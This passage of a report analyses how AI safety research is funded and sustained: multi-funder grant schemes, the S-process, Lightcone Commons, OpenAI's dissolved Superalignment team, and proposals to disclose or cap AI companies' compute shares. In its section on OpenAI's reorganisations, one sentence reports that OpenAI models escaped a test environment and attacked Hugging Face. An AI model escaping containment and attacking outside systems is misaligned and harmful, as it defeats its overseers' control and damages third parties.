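Majority voting would almost eliminate harmful grants, but would fund only about half as many good unusual projects as a single funder. Requiring a second supporter would result in fewer harmful grants and more good unusual projects than a single funder. For grants that could cause serious harm, this seems a better rule than letting each funder act alone or requiring consensus.

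Funders can also correct for the curse without a vote. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes that the curse affects all agents, whatever they know about their own fallibility. In the 100-proposal example, a funder that has approved a proposal should be 96 percent confident that the proposal is good. If the funder then learns that the other four rejected it, its confidence should drop to 91 percent. The drop is small because these funders also reject most good unusual projects.

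*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting alone. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that historical experience does not clearly support their principle. The principle is most persuasive for actions that nobody can undo, such as introducing rabbits to Australia. A funder can usually stop a research project by not renewing its grant, but it can't take back dangerous results that have already been published.

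### Shared advisers

If all five funders followed the same adviser, they would act like a single funder, with a 30 percent chance of approving the good project and a 10 percent chance of approving the harmful one. If they all followed the adviser half the time and otherwise judged independently, the chances would be 57 and 25 percent. Shared advice therefore reduces both the benefit and the danger of having several funders.

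AI safety funders share many people. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had confirmed 15 evaluators, according to Manifund's bulletin. Two of them, Lowe Lundin and Caleb Parikh, also work for the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August. Three others had recently advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Mowshowitz and Nate Soares.

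Some smaller funding schemes also share people with other funders. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has made more than 150 grants, and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. For its first reviewers, the new scheme grantmaking.ai recruited three people who already gave out money through Manifund, according to *Find funding fast*.

Some people advise several funders, so when one funder turns a researcher down, the same person may read the researcher's next application elsewhere. These advisers do not necessarily agree with one another, and a funder can choose advisers because their views differ.

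### Who can approve a grant

The main alternatives to Coefficient differ in how many people must agree before a researcher is paid.

| Source of money | Who decides | Time to a decision | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round | The donors, with recommenders' advice | About five months in 2026 | About $550,000 on average in 2026 |
| SFF Speculation Grants | Any of about 40 "Speculators" | Faster than the main round | $10,000 to $520,000 for groups in the 2025 round |
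| Lightcone Commons round | Each donor, for their own money | About two months after the deadline | No list published by 1 November |
| Lightcone Commons direct grants | Any invited grantor | One to two weeks (planned) | Limited by the grantor's budget |
| Manifund regranting | Any regrantor | Days | About $15,000 on average |
| Transformative AI Fund | A full-time head with part-time advisers | Six to eight weeks | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 |
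| Alignment Project | The UK AI Security Institute, for a group of backers | Months | Up to £1 million |

### The S-process

SFF's main rounds use the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Each recommender estimates how much good an applicant would do with its first dollars and how quickly the benefit of further dollars would decline. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, each time giving a little of that recommender's share to the applicant for which, by their estimates, the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss and revise their estimates until the last meeting (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Meanwhile, the donors say how much they want to defer to each recommender, and they can adjust the final amounts.

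Suppose three recommenders each control $100,000. One thinks a dollar for a mathematical theory group is worth 9 points, while the other two think it is worth 1. All three think a dollar for a model-testing project is worth 5. Ordinary scoring would favour the testing project because its average is higher, 5 against 3.7. Under the S-process, the theory group's one supporter funds it until another dollar would be worth less than 5 points there. SFF says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, much as a golden ticket does.

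SFF's 2025 results show how much one part of the panel can matter. SFF recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which supports AI safety researchers from many disciplines. The three recommenders on SFF's "Freedom Track" accounted for $1,002,000 of this, and the six on its main track for only $12,000. The main-track recommenders may still have liked PIBBSS but seen less reason to fund it once others had met its needs. MIRI's recommendation was similarly lopsided, but two of the main-track recommenders, Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI and presumably had to abstain.

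SFF also gives some of its money, about a tenth in 2025, according to the average of all the recommenders' views. That portion supplied $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000 and none of PIBBSS's money. A donor could therefore use the S-process to support both widely liked groups and groups with one strong supporter, and decide how much to spend on each kind.

Speculation Grants are faster. Each Speculator has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants at any time. A grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next main round, and SFF says over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. Any of the 40 Speculators can therefore get an applicant into the main round, and recommenders can also admit an application that no Speculator supported.

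### A dispute over harmful grants

In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs SFF's process, worried that some proposed grants might do more harm than good. It asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 of these grants and then decided which to block, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The opinions were not binding, but the company had at first told recommenders and Speculators that the panel could veto grants. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake and acknowledged that the process had caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some groups never got the money evaluators had recommended for them.

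Consulting others is a standard remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and an organisation that works in a field may notice dangers that a donor would miss. But it may also be judging its competitors, since at least three of the four panel members that agreed to be named had received SFF recommendations in 2025. The company tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but not who gave them. This makes it easier for panel members to speak frankly but harder for an applicant to answer a rival's objection.

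### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, uses a version of the S-process in which nobody can block another donor's grant. Habryka explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that donors and evaluators each list projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can also include evaluators in their lists, so that part of their money goes where those evaluators choose.

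When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $1 million wants a project to get up to $100,000, and a donor with $3 million wants it to get up to $150,000. They pay $25,000 and $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the larger donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Donors can change their minds or withdraw until the end of the round. After that, they must pay within two months or lose access to future rounds.

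Donors can also give trusted people budgets for immediate grants. If one of these grantors gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 repays the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $40,000. The grantor loses money only if the round rejects the project, so an early grant is a bet on what later evaluators will think. This could make grantors cautious about projects that only they understand. Habryka encourages donors to partly repay grantors for projects that the round narrowly rejects, and to give bigger budgets to grantors who chose well.

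Habryka originally planned a round every three months and now hopes to hold one every month. The first round was meant to distribute about $45 million, but by 1 November Lightcone Commons had published no list of grants. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them. If all $45 million went through the 15 evaluators, they would earn an average of $60,000 each. The fee pays for scarce expertise, but it also rewards evaluators for holding views that large donors like.

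### Regranting and small funds

Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who award the money as they see fit. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 people had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. A small project can start with just one supporter, and regrantors explain their choices publicly.

*Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people have the specialist knowledge or personal contacts to spot a few good opportunities, and that expanding their budgets is easier than building a foundation full of professional grantmakers. In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund proposed giving up to 40 candidates $50,000 each if it could raise $2 million. However, a $50,000 budget would not cover a year's salary for many researchers.

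The Long-Term Future Fund was once a common alternative for independent researchers. Until 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total, but its public database lists only 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025. Its managers closed it in 2026, partly because their parent organisation made it difficult to fund individuals, companies and policy-related work. Its decline shows that an alternative funder can disappear quickly even when total funding in a field is rising. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September, may replace some of this support. It has €50 million to spend over three to seven years and aims to respond within 21 days.

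### Government and pooled money

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from the institute and backers including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Its grants are large enough to pay for a university team. But because the backers pool their money, the project adds only one new place to apply, and an applicant the institute rejects can't ask Microsoft for its share of the fund.

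The project does add a decision-maker that depends on voters instead of a wealthy donor. Its independence from the companies that help pay for it depends on how much say those companies have in its choices. AI Forge, the DARPA and National Science Foundation programme, is another source, and in late 2026 it offered about $1.5 million for a year's work. Only US universities could apply, which excluded most independent AI safety groups.

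### Which work small funders found first

Some successful projects started with small grants. *Why self fund your regranting* reports that Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring how language models work internally, began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund. Google DeepMind and Anthropic later used it in their research. Timaeus, a group that studies how models develop during training, first got money from the regrantor Evan Hubinger, and two other regrantors added more because of his endorsement. SFF then recommended $426,000 for Timaeus in 2023 and $276,000 in 2025.

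The Long-Term Future Fund was an early supporter of MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and Open Philanthropy began supporting it later. Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* lists a $316,000 award to the programme among the best grants by the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF.

These cases show that small funders can find good projects early, but not that the projects would have failed without them. Stronger evidence would be an agenda that Open Philanthropy rejected, a smaller funder supported, and Open Philanthropy later adopted, but no clear example seems to be public. Most of the people who describe these successes also run or advise the funding schemes, and they say less about the many other projects the schemes funded.

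Some evidence suggests that separate sets of advisers choose differently. In 2023, SFF and Lightspeed Grants, a forerunner of Lightcone Commons, held rounds at the same time with different advisers, similar applicants and the same main donor, Jaan Tallinn. Of the 34 groups that SFF's process supported, only 11 also received Lightspeed money. But SFF set its amounts after Lightspeed's to avoid funding anyone twice, so the low overlap partly reflects coordination.

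Regrantors' choices seem to overlap more. Manifund's 331 grants went to 201 projects, or about 1.6 grants per project. Some were probably repeat grants from the same person, but the Timaeus case shows that regrantors also follow one another. This helps good projects grow quickly, but three supporters may then represent only one independent judgement.

Systematic evaluations are scarce. The Long-Term Future Fund's last detailed report covers grants up to March 2024, and its successor had published no grants by November 2026. SFF knows which recommenders wanted to fund each group, so it could ask outside researchers to rate past grantees' work without telling them who had supported each group. It could then compare groups that had one enthusiastic supporter with groups that most recommenders liked. In Wang's study of rejected conference papers, a single enthusiast was no better a guide than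 a random draw, which is a reason to run this test before relying more heavily on lone supporters.

### What several funders cost

A researcher with an unusual project who applies to the five funders one at a time, stopping at the first acceptance, will write 2.8 applications on average. If each application takes 40 hours to write and each funder takes two months to decide, that is about 110 hours of work and five and a half months of waiting. Applying to all five at once shortens the wait but takes 200 hours of writing and gives every funder another proposal to read. In 2026, grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in funding and funded 33 of them. If each application took one day, the applicants together spent more than two working years.

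Shared applications reduce the extra work that several funders create. Lightcone Commons imports proposals from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, and applicants can leave them open for later rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations that the fund's own donor did not fully fund, so that others can fund them. Donors can still disagree when they share only an application form, but sharing evaluations may lead them to the same conclusion.

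Having more funders also requires more evaluators. Habryka estimates that a new Lightcone Commons evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 hours for each quarterly round. At that rate, monthly rounds would take up to 360 hours a year, although each round would have fewer new proposals. Regranting recruits people who would not take a full-time grantmaking job, but distributing $100 million in grants of $15,000 would require more than 6,000 decisions.

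Small funders can more credibly refuse to rescue a weak project, but they may also be unable to fund a good one to completion. SFF's largest recommendation in 2025 was about $2 million. Donors can split larger costs through Lightcone Commons, but one year's funding for a laboratory as large as Redwood Research would use up most of the money in Lightcone Commons' first round.

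## Compute, staff and reorganisations inside AI companies

A safety team inside an AI company gets its salaries and a share of compute from the company instead of applying for grants. Managers revise both as priorities change. The team can run experiments that few outside groups could afford, including some on unreleased models. But the company is its only funder and can stop supporting an agenda without rejecting a proposal or announcing a decision.

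### What a team needs each quarter

Suppose the computer scientist with the mistake-detection method takes a job at such a company. The method would then depend on five things, each of which managers could change separately.

| What the team needs | How the agenda can continue by default | How it can end by default |
|---|---|---|
| A compute budget | Managers roll over last quarter's budget | The budget stays the same while models become more expensive to study |
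| Extra compute between budget rounds | A senior ally approves requests | Requests keep losing to product launches |
| Hiring slots | The company replaces people who leave | Posts stay empty |
| A reporting line | The team's manager believes in the work | A new manager asks the team to help with the next release |
| Access to models | The company uses the method to check every new model | Security rules restrict the team to old models |

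A team might get 600,000 GPU-hours a quarter (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). If a full test on the company's best model takes 100,000, the team can run six tests. If the next model takes four times as much compute to test, the same allocation covers only one. Nobody has cut the allocation, but the team can no longer find out whether its method works on the models that matter most. A team can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. If a team of ten loses two people a year and cannot replace them, it will have four left after three years.

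Defaults can also protect a weak agenda. Once a company uses a method in its release checks, whoever removes it must accept the blame if a later model causes harm. A manager may find it easier to keep funding the method than to ask whether it still works.

Compute is becoming more important than hiring. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. When AI agents do much of the research, a team that loses compute also loses most of its workforce.

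### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request "flex" compute for new projects between these quarterly reviews, but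 senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of compute.

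The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. But Leike had already said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Despite the shortage, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. According to one source, the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. It is not known whether those ideas were good, because the team could not test them properly.

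### What the 20 percent meant

OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent, and one of Kahn's sources listed several possibilities. To compare them, suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was 100 units a year, and its total doubled every year, reaching 800 in the fourth year.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute in year 4 |
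|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.8% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The last reading is common but doesn't fit the words "secured to date". The other three fit, but the team's first-year budget could differ by a factor of ten between them. A team that plans for 20 units and receives 2 has to abandon most of its experiments, even though the company may technically be keeping its promise.

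In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant its compute commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still honouring it. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports this interpretation. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence. Counting all safety work would let the company include, for example, filters that stop today's products from helping criminals.

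The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge under some readings. It does not seem to have published how much compute it has put toward the pledge so far. The Superalignment team could not have relied on a promise like this to start a three-year project. It would have needed a minimum amount of compute each year, a definition of the work that counted, and a named person who could enforce the minimum when a product team wanted the same chips.

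### What happened to the research

About 25 people were still on the Superalignment team when OpenAI dissolved it and moved them to other teams. In June 2024, OpenAI published a paper on finding interpretable features inside GPT-4, and Sutskever and Leike were among its authors. The paper is weak evidence that the agenda continued, because papers often come out months after a company stops funding the work.

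Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later in May to work on many of the same problems, including how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones. Having several employers in a field can therefore keep a research agenda going after one drops it, much as having several funders can. But a researcher who changes companies has to leave behind the code, the unpublished results and most of the team.

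After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a different approach to safety. Kahn reports that it emphasised testing models already in development much more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe. This may have been a reasonable change of strategy, but OpenAI published no research results that had led to it.

### More reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, reassigning its few members and making its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Despite its name, the team mainly helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission, so its closure was not comparable to that of the Superalignment team.

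The next change affected more research. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), staff learned from a July memo, first reported by Wired, that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

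In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI reportedly closed the team at the end of July, weeks after its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, then added a spokesperson's denial the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

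The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, and that nobody appears to have lost their job. They differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

The research depends more on who has compute and staff for problems that span those subjects. Suppose a model could hack into a laboratory and also help design a pathogen. The cybersecurity group might judge the first ability tolerable and the biology group the second, even though the combination is dangerous. Jain could assign people to study the combination, but each group would have to give up some of its own work. OpenAI has not published a list of the projects it continued or stopped after either change in 2026.

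### A cut with published reasons

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited research results as the reason for a similar cut in its work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network designed to break down another model's internal activity into features, ideally one per concept. The team had invested heavily in the technique and in 2024 released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers.

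In March 2025 the team reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request not in the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team therefore gave lower priority to basic research on the technique and moved on to other methods.

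This is the opposite of escalation of commitment, because the people who had built the tools chose to stop improving them. The team had found the tools helpful for spotting flaws in datasets, however, and in December 2025 it released a new collection for newer models.

The decision could still have been a mistake. Probes need labelled examples of whatever they are meant to detect, while one of the main hopes for sparse autoencoders is that they will reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, so a test with labelled examples favours probes. But because the team published its reasons, other researchers could make this objection, repeat the test or continue the work. When a company ends an agenda by refusing requests for compute, outsiders have no published reasons to check.

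### Separate or integrated teams

Safety researchers who work closely with product teams learn sooner whether their methods work. They can test new models before release, see how customers misuse them, and add a successful method to a product without persuading another department. Their managers also see more of their daily work and so, by Gross and Bergstrom's reasoning, can forgive more failures.

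But those managers may also be responsible for the next release. Suppose one project is certain to produce an improvement worth 10 units in three months, and another has a 50 percent chance of producing one worth 30 units in three years. The second is worth more on average, 15 units against 10, but it won't improve the next release. A manager whose performance review covers the coming year has a good reason to choose the first, and will probably describe the decision as setting priorities rather than cutting the second project.

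A separate team can protect the three-year project if it has its own budget. Superalignment had its own name and leaders, but it still depended on the quarterly compute round and on Sutskever's influence. A separate team can also persist too long. When its existence depends on one agenda, everyone may lose their jobs if they admit that the agenda has failed. They may therefore keep pursuing it, as managers at small drug companies kept developing their only candidate.

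Integration therefore probably makes a company more likely to stop long-term work too early, while separation makes it more likely to continue weak work too long. No study seems to have compared the two arrangements at AI companies, and frequent reorganisations would make a comparison difficult. A reasonable compromise would be to keep long-term researchers close to the newest models but have someone who isn't responsible for a release set their budget for at least a year at a time.

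### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed how much compute its safety research used, a figure outsiders rarely see. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, while research led by AI used about 12 percent.

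The 6 percent is safety work's share of Anthropic's research and development compute, which excludes compute that serves customers. If research and development used 70 percent of all the company's compute, safety work would have used about 4 percent of the total.

One week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety teams use 60 units of compute every week and other researchers use 940 during a large training run, which puts safety's share at 6 percent. When the run ends and the others use only 540, that share rises to 10 percent, although the safety teams' work hasn't changed. An average over a quarter would be more informative.

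IT之家 reports that, according to Anthropic, safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. Twenty people working on theory might use almost no compute. A low share therefore doesn't prove neglect, and a company could raise its share by choosing experiments that use more compute.

The share of compute that a company reports using for safety also depends on what it counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company that counts this training will report a higher share than one that counts only research on future risks, even if both use their compute in the same way.

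### Checking the numbers

Anthropic published the estimate as one of three measures of the pace of AI development. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk assessors.

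The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, wants every frontier company to publish such figures regularly and have independent auditors check them. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to establish both that the company uses the compute they can see in the way it says and that it has no compute hidden from them.

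*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping research that improves AI capabilities at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027, mainly to slow AI development. In the paper's example, capability research takes 64 percent of compute and other research takes 4 percent. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and the company would publish the totals. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

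They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise prefer to misclassify some harmless work rather than let companies relabel capability research as safety. These broad definitions make cheating harder, but under a cap they would also change which safety agendas survive. A way of reading a model's internal activity that also helps engineers fix training problems would have to compete for the scarce 15 percent. Researchers would have a reason to choose methods with no commercial use, which companies may be least likely to adopt.

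Audits may also be too imprecise to measure small shares of compute. In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method is not robust enough when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, an auditor could easily tell whether capability research had fallen from 64 percent to 15 percent, but not whether safety research was using 4 percent or almost nothing.

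Outsiders might also have to trust conclusions they can't check. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. An auditor could confirm a compute share in the same way, without revealing what the company had used the compute for.

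### Minimum shares

A minimum share would require a company to spend a certain proportion of its budget, rather than only disclose what it spends. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists called for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent, although Anthropic's figure is a share of compute, so the two are not strictly comparable.

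A company that has to raise the safety share of its compute from 6 percent to 10 can do new research or reclassify training it already does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors require the company to publish all code and results from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions, instead of trying to separate safety from capability research. The company would then gain little by using that compute to improve its products secretly.

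Publication would also let outsiders see failed projects as well as successful ones, so they could tell whether a company had stopped an agenda after poor results or had simply stopped running the experiments. Some safety research produces working attacks on AI systems, so there would have to be exceptions, but these would need careful definition because a company could call almost anything too dangerous to publish.

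The Institute for Progress (IFP) would require companies to move compute and staff towards safety research, or towards wider use of existing AI, only after automated AI research had passed a specified risk threshold. This avoids restricting useful work unnecessarily. But safety teams could not plan around compute that might arrive suddenly in two years or never, and they would have trouble hiring and training enough people to use it well if it came.

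### Where the extra compute should come from

When a company gives more of its compute to safety, it has less for other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts by giving 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. With that split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator in the model tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each advance can arrive.

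Taking the compute from customers keeps capability advances on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but also exposes people to the risks at each stage for longer and makes customers wait longer for the finished system. Halving the capability share delays completion by only about four months, because compute keeps growing and extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally.

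The better source of compute for extra safety research depends on what happens to the capability researchers' compute once they have finished. If customers can use all of it, delaying capability research deprives them of a lot of service, so the compute should come from customers instead. For each unit of service that customers lose, taking compute from them reduces Gan's measure of cumulative risk by 0.084, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If customers can use none of the freed compute, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111 and it becomes the better source. The better source changes when customers' share after completion is about 64 percent.

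Gan adds that the answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute, and that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the compute should come from capability research, however much customers can use. This conclusion is uncertain because some of the 73 percent presumably goes to free users, safety and internal work, and another estimate in the paper would allow the total share not spent on paying customers to be as low as 62 percent.

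In the main scenario, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the company uses more of the safety compute early, when the knowledge can reduce more of the later risk. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The starting figures and the rate at which compute produces safety knowledge are assumptions. In the model, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns.

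Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing constant shares before knowing how well safety research works, unless the research also improves capabilities. A company could therefore promise its safety researchers a stable share before deciding which agenda to fund. The model treats safety research as a single activity, so it doesn't show how to divide that share. But a guaranteed total would make the choice between agendas easier, because if the compute stays with safety research when a team admits failure, the team has less reason to persist with a method that has stopped working and can try another.
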